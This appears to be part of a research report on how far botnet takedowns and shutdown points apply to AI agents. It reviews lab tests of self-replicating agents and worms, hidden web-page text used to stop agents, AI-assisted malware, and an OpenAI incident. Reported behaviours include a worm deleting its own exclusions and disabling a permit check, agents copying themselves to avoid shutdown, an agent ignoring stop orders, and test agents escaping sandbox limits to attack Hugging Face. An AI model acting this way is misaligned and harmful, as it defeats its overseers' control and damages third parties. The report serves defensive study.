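| Waledac, March 2010 | Communications cut | Not significant | −3.5% |
| Bredolab, October 2010 | Seizure and arrest | −11.8% | −17.2% |
| Rustock, March 2011 | Seizure | −20.2% | −13.9% |
| Coreflood, April 2011 | Communications cut | −7.3% | +13.8% |
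| Grum, July 2012 | Communications cut | −11.3% | +49.4% |
| Virut, January 2013 | Communications cut | −21.7% | +113.8% |

The other five takedowns produced no fall in either period. Edwards and colleagues stopped at six weeks because they could not attribute any later change to a takedown. Six weeks is therefore the limit of what their method could detect, and they did not measure how long any botnet took to recover.

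They also measured spam worldwide, whichever botnet sent it. A recovery in the spam rate could therefore mean either that a botnet had come back or that it had been destroyed for good and its customers had hired another. The two largest rebounds, after the Grum and Virut takedowns, should be interpreted with particular caution. From mid-2012 the trap showed spam falling steadily while the anti-spam organisation Spamhaus recorded a brief rise, so the trap may have missed a change in spammers' methods.

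The two largest lasting falls both followed police seizures of equipment. Edwards and colleagues noted this but did not claim that the seizures caused the falls, and two cases are too few to show that they did. Results also differed by region. Six weeks after the Grum takedown, spam from South America had fallen significantly, while spam from elsewhere had risen.

Edwards and colleagues concluded that something other than takedowns probably drove the long decline in spam. Their model placed turning points in December 2010, when email providers were getting better at filtering, and in June 2012. In 2011, researchers showed that a handful of banks processed most of the payments from spam customers. Visa then tightened its rules for merchants, and spammers complained that they could no longer keep a reliable card processor. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that payment processing was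 a shutdown point that spammers found harder to replace than a server.

Ife and colleagues' own data show how differently operators respond. They used records of downloads on 12 million computers with Symantec security software, sampled one day a week for a year from October 2015, and followed three malware operations that police had targeted:

- Dridex grew during a 60-day sinkhole operation and began to shrink only in March 2016. The defenders may have redirected its command servers while its operators kept spreading it from others.
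- Dorkbot's use of servers dipped sharply after a seizure in December 2015, but there was no visible long-term effect.
- Upatre, a program that installed other malware, fell steeply after Russian police moved against the operators of Dyre, the malware it mainly delivered. In April 2016 its operators switched to a different set of domains and ways of spreading it.

These records track the spread of malware to new computers. They don't show whether the operators could still control machines they had infected earlier.

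### The machines left behind

Asghari and colleagues analysed logs from Conficker's sinkhole, which recorded infected machines directly, for 62 countries from February 2009 to September 2014. The operators had abandoned the botnet years before, so almost all of the decline came from people cleaning or replacing their computers. In the median country, the number of infected machines fell by 37 percent a year. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years.

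Several governments and industry groups had set up national centres to speed up cleanup. The centres passed sinkhole data to internet providers, which were supposed to warn their customers. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that countries with a centre cleaned up faster than the rest. Staff in Germany and the Netherlands said providers had received the Conficker data. The providers may have ignored it because the botnet no longer seemed dangerous.

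About 15 percent of the internet addresses in the Gameover Zeus sinkhole also appeared in Conficker's, although each botnet had infected only a small share of the world's computers. The exact overlap is uncertain because computers can change or share addresses, and a day-by-day comparison gave 6 percent. Either figure suggests that a computer left with one disabled infection was likely to be open to others, as were the machines that WannaCry's kill switch protected.

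The choice of data helps explain why these studies seem to disagree. *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (van Eeten, Lone and colleagues, 2016), commissioned by the Dutch government, assessed a clearing house that gave nine internet providers and two other organisations data on infected machines. It compared infections per subscriber across providers and countries, using spam and several sinkholes. According to the report, a sinkhole identifies infected machines very accurately but covers only one botnet, while spam reveals machines from many botnets but with more false alarms. Most takedowns look short-lived when judged by total spam, whereas the Conficker operation, judged by its own sinkhole, kept a botnet from its owners for six years. Michel van Eeten worked on all three studies, so they are not fully independent.

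### The case for persistence

In *Zero Botnets* (2021), a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, Kepner, Bernays and colleagues are more optimistic than Edwards and colleagues. They describe takedowns as taking months or years, as defenders identify victims and infected machines, study the malware, repair what they can and seize the domains. They write that this "seems to have been effective in many cases", and want defenders to do it faster and more often. They also propose a network of monitoring stations to spot botnets while they are still forming and easier to disrupt. Such monitoring raises concerns about privacy and government surveillance, which they do not try to settle in their technical analysis.

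Their statement about effectiveness is a judgement, not a new measurement. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) interviewed officials, industry insiders and lawyers about police-led operations and likewise concluded that these work "with caveats", but noted that there is no standard measure of their effectiveness. Conficker best supports the optimistic view, because the working group kept blocking new domain names for as long as infected machines kept trying them. McColo's providers acted only once, and the botnets had moved by the time spam recovered.

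Sustained takedown efforts need funding. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *To Get to Zero Botnets, Don’t Wait for Governments to Lead*, private companies have led many if not most takedowns, and Microsoft alone has pursued more than a dozen. None of these companies has enough incentive to make the work a priority, and the outside organisations that coordinated takedowns have struggled to keep going. Kepner and colleagues add that governments give low priority to botnets not involved in major fraud or wiretapping.

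### Operations in 2025 and 2026

Operation Endgame, which Europol coordinates, is the largest attempt so far at repeated takedowns. It mainly targets programs that criminals use to install other malware, such as ransomware. In May 2024 police took down more than 100 servers and seized about 2,000 domains. A year later they took down about 300 servers and 650 domains and obtained arrest warrants for 20 people. A third round in November 2025 disabled more than 1,000 servers.

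Some of the targets returned between rounds. Police hit the program Bumblebee in May 2024, but it was back by October, and they targeted it again the next year. They hit DanaBot in May 2025, and it reappeared in a new version that November. Gaps of five or six months are long enough to cost criminals money, but one round did not stop either program permanently.

Aisuru and Kimwolf consisted of home devices such as routers, cameras and Android television boxes, which their operators used to flood websites with record amounts of traffic. In December 2025 unknown parties took down Kimwolf's domains at least three times. Its operators responded by publishing the location of their servers on the Ethereum blockchain, as Glupteba's operators had done on the Bitcoin blockchain. Kimwolf also recovered from almost no devices to about two million within days of one takedown by infecting vulnerable devices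 again.

In March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany seized the infrastructure behind Aisuru, Kimwolf and two similar botnets, which together had infected more than three million devices. Infected devices, such as television boxes, remain vulnerable to other operators after a takedown because seizing servers does not repair them and their owners rarely know that anything is wrong.

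### How far the comparison with AI agents holds

Every botnet in this record had a controller who wanted it to survive, so defenders had to discover its dependencies in secret and act before the controller noticed. An AI agent's operator may want to be able to stop it, and can prepare by keeping a dependency, telling the supplier whom to contact and testing whether withdrawal works. The failure rate of takedowns is therefore a poor guide to how well such a dependency would work with a willing operator. It is a better guide to agents whose operators resist. For those agents, the record suggests that withdrawing a dependency will work for a while and that defenders should expect to act more than once.

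A botnet machine that can reach only a sinkhole mostly sits idle until it receives commands, but an agent running an open-weight model already has its task and might continue working without its controller.

When police removed Emotet and Qakbot, they were deleting software that the computers' owners had never wanted. Someone who deliberately runs an agent on their own computer would probably object, and could reinstall it the same day. Police would then have to deal with each owner or seize each machine, and could not rely on a single command to clear hundreds of thousands of computers.

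## Laboratory tests of AI agents that run without a provider

An AI agent that runs an open-weight model still needs a computer powerful enough for the model, and its owner can switch the computer off. An agent that could break into other suitable computers and install itself there would no longer depend on any one owner. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups tested whether agents can do this, using machines the researchers controlled.

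In early 2025, the evidence suggested that AI models could do parts of self-replication but not all of it. That year the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published RepliBench, which split self-replication into separate skills such as obtaining computing power and installing a model on it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten tries on 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), but RepliBench never tested the skills in sequence. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) cites RepliBench among several studies that had dismissed smaller open-weight models as too weak to be a serious threat of this kind. Both 2026 papers found that such models can now self-replicate from start to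 finish, at least against easy targets.

### Copying a model onto another computer

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous capabilities in AI, gave an agent the address of a web server with a planted flaw. They told it to break in and install a copy of a model there, along with the software that turns the model into an agent. A run succeeded if the copied model, running on that server, answered a request.

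They tested four open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen family and six closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Their published rates leave out runs where the model refused the task, so the table also gives the rate for all runs.

| Model | Weights | Success, excluding refusals | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Open | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Open | 0 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
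| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Open | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Closed | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.1 | Closed | 0 of 85 | 0 of 127 |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |

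The rates excluding refusals better indicate what a determined attacker could do, because refusals were inconsistent and anyone with a model's weights can train it not to refuse. The rates also rose quickly. Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.6 nine months later, and stronger models have come out since.

The closed models could not copy themselves because their weights stay on their developers' servers, so they installed a Qwen model instead. Anthropic or OpenAI could have ended a run by closing the account behind it, but neither company had any control over the Qwen copy once it was working.

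A copy could also make further copies. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India in turn. Each copy ran its own model and attacked the next machine without human help. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers ended it there. A single completed chain doesn't show how often this would work. When the researchers staged the steps separately with the largest Qwen model, it succeeded in 9 percent of runs at the second step and 6 percent at the third, excluding refusals. At the third step it refused in 327 of 421 runs. The tendency to refuse is part of the weights, so each copy keeps it, and it can slow an agent down even without a provider.

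Most of the successful agents copied the weights from the machine they were running on. Some downloaded them from Hugging Face instead, which the researchers had not suggested. Those runs had an external dependency, since the site could have refused the download, but the agents could then have copied the weights from their own machine.

Air and colleagues gave the agents a lot of help. They told the agents which server to attack, and gave that server a single easy flaw, no defences, and suitable graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large models. They also left login details where an intruder would find them, which real web applications rarely do. They think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding servers that have such chips and are also reachable and vulnerable, but they did not test that step.

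### Spreading through a whole network

Guan and colleagues, based mainly at the University of Toronto, tested whether an agent could find its own targets and spread through a whole network. They built a worm around an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one GPU, without retraining the model. The worm examined each machine it reached and worked out an attack to suit it, whereas WannaCry relied on one flaw. The researchers left many details out of the paper to keep criminals from rebuilding the worm.

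The researchers released the agent in an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, or simulated computers. The network imitated a company's, with servers, workstations and devices such as a printer and a camera. The researchers did 15 runs, each of which began with one copy of the agent and lasted seven days without human direction.

On average, the worm gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and left a working copy on 20.4 of them, or 62 percent of the network. Some copies were seven generations removed from the first.

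Single attempts often failed. In 954 attempts, the agent correctly identified the planted flaw 785 times, took control 346 times and launched a copy 306 times. When it found the right flaw but still failed, the cause was usually an error in the code it wrote. One machine was taken over in all 15 attempts against it, and another in only 1 of 54. The worm spread anyway because each new copy could try again where others had failed.

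Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The researchers gave the worm public information about these flaws, and it took control in 41 of 67 attempts. The worm's owner could therefore keep an ageing model useful by giving it new documents, without help from the model's developer.

Guan and colleagues kept this worm from using any commercial AI service, so no company could have stopped it by refusing its requests, closing its account or retiring its model. A real worm, however, might find passwords to such services on the machines it infects. The experiment shows that an agent can do serious damage without a provider.

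In the 15 runs, the infected machines did not run their own models because the laboratory had only 30 GPUs to share. Each copy of the worm sent its requests back through the copies that had produced it to the first machine, which forwarded them to the laboratory's GPUs. Switching off those GPUs, or the first machine, would have left every copy without a model. The researchers write that "no single point of control can be taken offline to interrupt its spread", which was true of the worm's design but not of these runs.

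Guan and colleagues tested separately whether the worm could set up its model on a new machine. They gave the agent administrator access to machines with real GPUs, so it did not have to break in. It installed the model and launched a copy that used it in 22 of 32 attempts. When the copy relied on the laboratory's GPUs instead, the launch succeeded in 30 of 32 attempts. The researchers attribute most of the difference to the extra software that a local model needs, and expect better preparation to close much of the gap.

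In the four-machine chain by Air and colleagues, each copy did run its own model. Together, the two studies make it likely that a worm could carry its model through a network, but neither tested this on a large scale.

A worm of this kind would still depend on computing power. Guan and colleagues estimate from sales figures that Nvidia, the largest maker of data-centre GPUs, shipped 15 to 20 million of them in four years, most of them large enough to run the model the team used. Air and colleagues note that only a small share of the servers reachable from the internet have suitable GPUs. Each server's owner could cut off only their own machine, whereas the provider of a hosted model could stop a worm that relied on it everywhere.

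### The copy that staff missed

Guan and colleagues left one run out of their averages because they had accidentally packaged the worm with a file containing the administrator passwords for the whole test network. The agent found the passwords and shared them among its copies, which then spread much faster than usual. After 80 hours, staff stopped the copies by hand but missed one. That copy still had the passwords, passed them on to new copies and spread through the network again.

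Staff had removed almost all the copies of the worm, but it could still spread because the passwords still worked, the machines were still vulnerable and the surviving copy could still reach a model. New passwords would have slowed the second wave, although the surviving copy could have gone back to looking for flaws. If this run used the laboratory's shared GPUs, as the main runs did, switching them off would have disabled every copy at once, including the one nobody had noticed.

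Defenders who control a shutdown point therefore don't need to know where all the copies are. Without one, they have to find every copy or remove copies faster than the rest can replicate. Botnets such as Kimwolf have also recovered from takedowns, but they had operators who wanted to rebuild them, while the worm in the laboratory recovered without anyone directing it.

This was one accidental run, and few intruders obtain every password in a network. The run shows that a single missed copy can undo a shutdown, but not how often that would happen.

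The worm also interfered with controls inside its own software. The researchers had given it a list of addresses to leave alone, and it sometimes deleted an address from the list so that it could attack it. Several times it removed part of a launch-permit check that was preventing its copies from starting. In two runs it set up an infected machine to restart the worm's copy if someone stopped that copy. Nobody had asked for any of this, although the worm's general goal of keeping copies running may explain it.

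None of these changes let the worm out of the test network, because the barriers that contained it ran on the host computers, outside the virtual machines. An off switch is weak if it is part of software that the agent can edit. The restarting copies also mean that a machine that looks clean just after defenders stop the program may not stay clean.

### Copying under threat of termination

The agents in both of these studies copied themselves because researchers had told them to. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents would copy themselves without an explicit instruction. The study, from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, covered 21 models, counting some twice because they ran both with and without extended reasoning.

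In the most relevant test, the agent was one of several running copies of an online service, and an automatic process kept shutting copies down to save resources. The researchers told the agent to keep the service available without saying how. They recorded whether it started more copies and whether it set up a separate installation that the automatic process would not shut down. They called the second behavior an escape. They ran ten trials with each model.

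Eighteen of the 21 models started a new copy in at least one trial, and seven escaped at least once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, escaped in seven of its ten trials. Claude Sonnet 4 started new copies in all ten and escaped in four. GPT-4o started copies in nine and escaped in two, while o4-mini started copies in all ten but never escaped. Many models kept adding copies to the installation that was being cut back, which had no lasting effect.

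These results are weak evidence that agents want to survive. Zhang and colleagues had asked for uninterrupted service, and an engineer with the same instructions might well have started more copies. They had also given the agents access to the system that manages the copies, so the agents didn't have to break into anything. The closed models ran on their developers' servers, and any new copies would presumably have needed the same provider, so an agent that escaped the automatic process could still be easy for its provider to stop.

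Another test by Zhang and colleagues comes closer to measuring disobedience. They asked agents to deal with a surge in demand, then repeated the task with a ban on using the system's resources. o4-mini made copies in nine of ten trials without the ban and in two with it. When the researchers also told the agent that it would be shut down if it failed, o4-mini made copies in three. They treat the increase as a sign that survival pressure can override a restriction, but a difference of one trial could easily be chance.

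They also write that the Claude models obeyed the ban perfectly. Their figures support this only for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which stopped copying altogether. Claude Sonnet 4 still made copies in every trial despite the ban, with or without the threat. One version of Qwen3-32b did so in nine trials out of ten. For these two models, the ban tested obedience much more than the threat did.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the termination test again. It comes from the same laboratory and gives the same figures, except for two rows that appear to have been swapped, so it is not independent confirmation. All the models in these tests date from 2024 to mid-2025.

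Other evidence suggests that agents rarely copy themselves unprompted. Air and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute found no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, although success on replication tasks rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025. For now, the evidence supports more concern about people deliberately releasing such agents than about agents copying themselves unprompted.

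### Stopping an agent through the pages it reads

An agent that browses the web depends on websites for information, and website owners control what it reads there. Lee and Park (2026), in *AI Kill Switch for Malicious Web-based LLM Agents*, tested whether a website could use this to stop a malicious agent. They put text in web pages where human visitors would not normally see it. The text was meant to make the agent's model recognise its task as harmful and refuse to continue. This method needs no cooperation from the agent's operator or the company behind its model.

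Lee and Park built three websites and gave agents three kinds of harmful task: collecting personal information, writing divisive comments on news articles and looking for security weaknesses in a site. They tested five commercial models and a version of Meta's open-weight Llama model altered to suppress its refusals. The added text raised the agents' refusal rate from 13.2 percent to 80.9 percent and lowered the rate at which they completed the harmful task from 78 percent to 9.1 percent. Simpler warnings, tested for comparison, made little difference.

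The altered Llama model is the most relevant to agents without a provider. With the added text, it never succeeded at collecting personal information or finding weaknesses, and its success rate at writing divisive comments fell from 86 to 23 percent. Lee and Park conclude that the method does not rely entirely on a model's safety training, because a model that follows instructions may also follow an instruction to stop.

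GPT-5.1 was less predictable. When asked to find security weaknesses, it explicitly refused only 37 percent of the time, but its success rate still fell from 46 percent to zero because it discussed the subject in general terms instead of carrying out the task. In a commercial browsing agent that also looks at images of the page, GPT-5.1 almost completely stopped collecting personal information but still wrote divisive comments in 48 percent of runs, down from 88 percent.

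An attacker who expected the hidden text could largely defeat it. In tests, such an attacker's agents succeeded at collecting personal information in 79 percent of runs and at writing divisive comments in 84 percent. The attacker's costs rose by about a third, and each page took about three times as long to process. Lee and Park then added a countermeasure, which cut success at collecting personal information to 8 percent. Agents still wrote divisive comments in 97 percent of runs, but the comments were no longer related to the article.

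The text also obstructed harmless agents, cutting GPT-4o's success rate on a standard set of web tasks from 13.1 to 4.4 percent. Rewording the text solved that problem but made three of the models at least ten percentage points less likely to refuse harmful tasks. A website could limit the side effects by protecting only its sensitive pages.

The method will probably not work as well on newer agents. The newest models Lee and Park tested came out in late 2025. Criminals hide instructions in web pages to hijack other people's agents, so developers have good reason to train their models to ignore such text. A model trained this way might also ignore a website's request to stop.

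Even when the method works, it is closer to a stop command than to withdrawing something the agent needs. The agent abandons one task on one site, but the program and its model remain intact, and its operator can send it somewhere else. Lee and Park did not test their method on an agent that spreads between computers.

### The case for ordinary defences

Marcus Hutchins, who registered WannaCry's kill-switch domain, thinks people exaggerate how much AI changes. In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (September 2026), he argues that attacks have spread by themselves for decades. In 1988, the Morris worm infected about a tenth of the internet in less than 24 hours. In 2003, the number of machines infected by the SQL Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds.

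AI agents are slow by comparison. The worm that Guan and colleagues built took about five days to reach half of a 33-machine network, because it had to query its model hundreds of times for each target. The agents that Air and colleagues tested took 30 to 60 minutes to make each copy. Defenders would have time to react to either if they noticed it, but Air and colleagues cite a 2024 figure from the security company Mandiant of ten days for the median time to detect an intrusion.

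Hutchins also thinks most criminals have little use for AI agents, since cheaper and more reliable tools already work. He cites a UK AI Security Institute test in which Claude Mythos Preview took over an undefended simulated network in only three of ten attempts. He calculates that each attempt cost between $2,500 and $12,500, and that a criminal could hire several people for the price of one success. This argument is weaker for a worm that runs an open-weight model on stolen computers, because its owner pays nothing for each new infection. Hutchins does not discuss the study by Guan and colleagues.

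He recommends measures that work against any intruder, whether or not it uses AI. Organisations should give each account only the access it needs, block unnecessary connections between computers, and automatically isolate any machine that shows clear signs of an attack. He warns that defenders often clean one infected machine without noticing that the intruder has moved to another, and that an intruder can return using stolen passwords that nobody has changed. The laboratory evidence supports him on this point, since the missed copy in Toronto survived in much the same way.

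Guan and colleagues recommend many of the same defences. They call their test network a worst case because every machine could connect to every other. Each machine had at least one planted flaw, and none had antivirus software, an active firewall or any other system to detect and block attacks. They had not built the worm to hide, so it left regular traces that monitoring software could have looked for. A criminal might build a worm that hides better, but neither kind has been tested against defenders trying to stop it from the start. The servers in the study by Air and colleagues were also undefended.

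The tests therefore leave open whether an agent without a provider could survive in a well-run network. Ordinary defences may well be enough to stop it, but they protect only the networks whose owners use them. Conficker survived for years on machines that their owners had neglected. If an agent can run on such machines, a careful company can keep it out of its own network but can't shut it down elsewhere.

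## Agents and AI-assisted malware observed in use

Most of the AI-assisted malware that security companies have publicly described gets its output from a hosted model, although a worm in a laboratory can carry its own. The company that runs a hosted model can cut off the malware that uses it. Many lawful agents have the same dependency. In the best-documented cases from 2025 and 2026, someone had the means to stop the software all along, and the damage depended on how long they took to notice the problem and act.

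### Malware that calls a hosted model

A program identifies itself to a hosted model with an access key tied to a customer's account, and the provider can revoke that key.

In June 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group found a program called PROMPTFLUX that asked Google's model Gemini to rewrite its code so that antivirus software would not recognise it. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reports that the program contained its own API key and always requested the newest version of the model, so Google could not have broken it just by retiring an old version. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind it. But PROMPTFLUX was unfinished and could not yet break into a device, so the case doesn't show how much revoking a key would hinder malware already in use.

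APT28, a Russian state hacking group, deployed the PROMPTSTEAL malware against Ukraine. Google's researchers had not previously seen malware query a language model in a live operation. PROMPTSTEAL was disguised as an image generator while it requested commands from a language model to collect information about the computer and copy the user's documents. The model was an open-weight one from Alibaba's Qwen family, but the malware still depended on a provider because it used a copy hosted by Hugging Face, probably with stolen keys. Hugging Face could have refused its requests, and the rightful owners of the keys could have cancelled them.

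Revoking a key can also work where a model's safety training does not. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes HONESTCUE, malware that prompts Gemini for code to download and start a second piece of malware. The request looks harmless on its own, so Gemini is unlikely to refuse it, but Google can still close the account that sends it.

| Malware | Where its model runs | Status | Who could cut off the model |
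|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Google's servers | Experimental | Google |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Hugging Face's service | Used against Ukraine | Hugging Face, or the owners of the stolen keys |
| QUIETVAULT | Whatever AI tools the victim has installed | Used in attacks | The victim, or the provider behind the tools |
| HONESTCUE | Google's servers | Probably a proof of concept | Google |
| PROMPTSPY | Google's servers | Working Android malware | Google, until the operators supply a new key |
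| PromptLock | A machine that runs an open-weight model | Proof of concept | Whoever controls that machine |

Losing the model would impair some of these programs more than others. QUIETVAULT steals login tokens for two services that software developers use, and it needs AI only to search the computer for further secrets, so without a model it would still steal the tokens. It uses the victim's own AI tools, so a provider that closed the account would presumably also cut off an innocent customer.

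Built-in keys help defenders find such malware. SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, searched a year of files on the malware-scanning site VirusTotal for access keys and for instructions addressed to a language model. SentinelOne's *LABScon25 Replay* reports that the search found more than 7,000 files with over 6,000 different keys. Most were harmless programs that exposed a key, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*. The search also found MalTerminal, which may be the earliest malware of this kind, though the researchers found no evidence that anyone had used it.

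These discoveries probably overstate how much AI-assisted malware depends on a provider. A search for keys cannot find a program that needs no key because it runs its own model. Google's researchers can also see misuse of Gemini more easily than misuse of other models, which may be why half the programs in the table use Gemini.

### How attackers replace a lost key or account

PROMPTSPY takes over Android phones and uses Gemini to read the screen and decide where to tap. Its developers prepared for its Gemini key to be revoked. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) explains that the program starts with a built-in key, but its operators can send it a new key or a new server address while it runs. Revoking one key would therefore interrupt the program only until its operators sent another. To block its access to Gemini for longer, defenders would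 also have to disrupt the server that delivers the new keys, as they do with a botnet.

PROMPTSPY still depends heavily on Google. Its operators can restart it through a Google notification service, and Google's security software for Android blocks the known versions. Google also disabled the assets of the people behind it.

The same report describes other attackers who register accounts automatically, abuse free trials and switch to new accounts as providers close the old ones. They also buy access through intermediaries that hide who is sending the requests. Xanthorox, which its sellers advertised to criminals as an independent model, relied on commercial models with their safeguards bypassed, so its customers had an external dependency they may not have known about.

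An attacker can also use several providers at once. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a case that Amazon's cloud division disclosed in February, in which a Russian-speaking hacker with limited skills broke into more than 600 firewall devices in at least 55 countries over five weeks. The hacker used one commercial AI service to do most of the planning and write the tools, and a second for help inside a particular network. If either company had closed the account, the hacker could have continued with the other. The hacker usually gave up on well-defended targets and looked for easier ones, so ordinary security stopped some attacks that a provider might have stopped.

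PromptLock is ransomware that uses a model to generate the code it needs at each stage of an attack. SonicWall, a security vendor, identifies the model as gpt-oss:20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. PromptLock is compatible with Ollama, a program for running such models on one's own machine, so it does not need an AI company's service and OpenAI cannot cut it off. Someone still has to provide a computer that can run the model and that the malware can reach. If a criminal rented one server to run the model for many victims, the hosting company could shut down that server and stop every copy from getting new code, as with a botnet's command-and-control server.

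### The espionage campaign that Anthropic cut off

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group of hackers who were using Claude to break into organisations around the world. It called the group GTG-1002 and judged that the Chinese state was probably behind it. Anthropic reported in November that the group had about 30 targets and that Claude had done 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

Anthropic ran the model, so it could end an account's access immediately without a court order or help from another company. Finding out which accounts to close took longer. Anthropic investigated for about ten days after the first detection and banned accounts as it identified them. Those ten days don't include anything the hackers did before they were detected. The bans also did not stop the group from trying another company's model.

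Providers struggle to tell attackers from defenders because both ask for similar things. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a hacker, apparently linked to China, who asked Gemini to identify weaknesses in a compromised system. Gemini refused, but helped after the hacker claimed to be taking part in a hacking contest. A provider that cut off everyone who asked such questions would lose many students and security researchers.

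The provider of a hosted model can also learn about an attack from the attacker's requests. Iranian hackers once asked Gemini for help with a program that contained the address of their command-and-control server and the key that encrypted its traffic. Google used this information to disrupt the wider campaign. If the hackers had run a model on their own computer, Google would have had no account to close and would not have learned about the server.

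### OpenClaw, an agent on the user's own computer

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent. Since its release in November 2025, it has become popular with software developers, who let it manage their email, calendars and files. It runs on the user's computer but often calls a hosted model. When it does, it has at least two shutdown points, the computer and the hosted model.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, connected the AI agent OpenClaw to her inbox and told it to confirm before acting. It began deleting her messages in bulk. She wrote that it ignored the stop orders she sent from her phone, and she had to run to the computer. Her account covers a single incident, but it shows an agent failing to obey an ordinary stop command while its owner still had physical control of the machine.

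Her email provider, which controlled the mailbox, could also have halted the deletion. If she was using a hosted model, its provider could have done so by no longer responding to the agent's requests. Neither had any reason to intervene, because the deletions would have looked the same to them whether or not she approved. With mistakes of this kind, usually only the owner knows that something is wrong, so a shutdown point is useful only if the owner can reach it quickly.

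Some computer owners don't know that they have an agent. Krebs on Security reports that an attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant, installed the agent OpenClaw on thousands of computers without their owners' consent. The owners could have switched the agent off, but they had to discover it first.

Poor security can also let strangers take control of an agent. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security tester, found hundreds of OpenClaw installations with control pages open to the internet. Anyone who found one could read every password and key the agent held, and impersonate its owner. Malware such as PROMPTSTEAL could then use the stolen keys.

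### Agents that hold cryptocurrency

An agent on a rented server needs money to keep running. Some developers have experimented with agents that hold cryptocurrency, including Truth Terminal and Spore.fun. A cryptocurrency wallet belongs to whoever has its secret key, so no bank can close it.

According to *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an agent that supported itself would have to earn at least as much as it spent on its model, tools, servers and transaction fees, including the cost of failed attempts. Some companies that sell access to models or rent out computers already accept cryptocurrency, so such an agent might not need a bank account. But Qu and colleagues point out that whoever controls its server or accounts could still stop it, however much money it had. An agent that posts on a social network, as Truth Terminal does on X, also needs the network to keep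 its account open.

The wallet may not be independent either. A developer who shares a wallet with several agents can empty it. Qu and colleagues expect early versions to use shared wallets because developers will want some of the profits.

There is little evidence so far that agents can earn enough to cover their own costs. Qu and colleagues cite one that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, through a platform that could have removed it. They also cite a 2025 test in which a leading agent completed 2.5 percent of realistic freelance projects to an acceptable standard. Models have improved a great deal since then, so current agents would probably complete more. Even a profitable agent would be easy to stop if it bought everything from one supplier.

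### OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI controlled everything its agents needed when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Most of them used an unreleased research model, and they ran on OpenAI's computers as part of a hacking test called ExploitGym. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They got around both restrictions through an internal service that supplied them with software, and they used the same service as a message board.

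About 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 of them joined the attack, according to Greenblatt (2026), who helped investigate the incident for the research groups METR and Redwood Research. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. They targeted it as a possible source of answers to the test.

OpenAI had several opportunities to stop the agents earlier. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

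| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent use the message board and noticed forbidden internet access | The training runs continued |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocked out the software service | OpenAI rebuilt the service and revoked the agents' credentials, then resumed testing on 7 July |
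| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board | None until 19 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face removed them and, on 16 July, disclosed the attack |
| 19 July | A security alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI began stopping the test runs five and a half hours later |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI reported the model family shut down, then found another version | OpenAI shut down the remaining version on 29 July |

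The repair in early July resembled a botnet takedown. OpenAI removed the credentials and the route the agents had been using, but it let new test runs start with the same model. Agents found another route within about a day of the restart. They did this themselves, whereas a botnet's human operators usually have to arrange a replacement after a takedown. The agents still depended on OpenAI for their model and their computers.

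Hugging Face had more success at protecting itself. Its AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company then fixed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. But the agents kept running, and over the next few days they moved further into OpenAI's network.

Hugging Face could not ask the agents' provider to cut them off, because it did not know which model they were using. OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The two companies made the connection on 20 July, after OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced some of those credentials.

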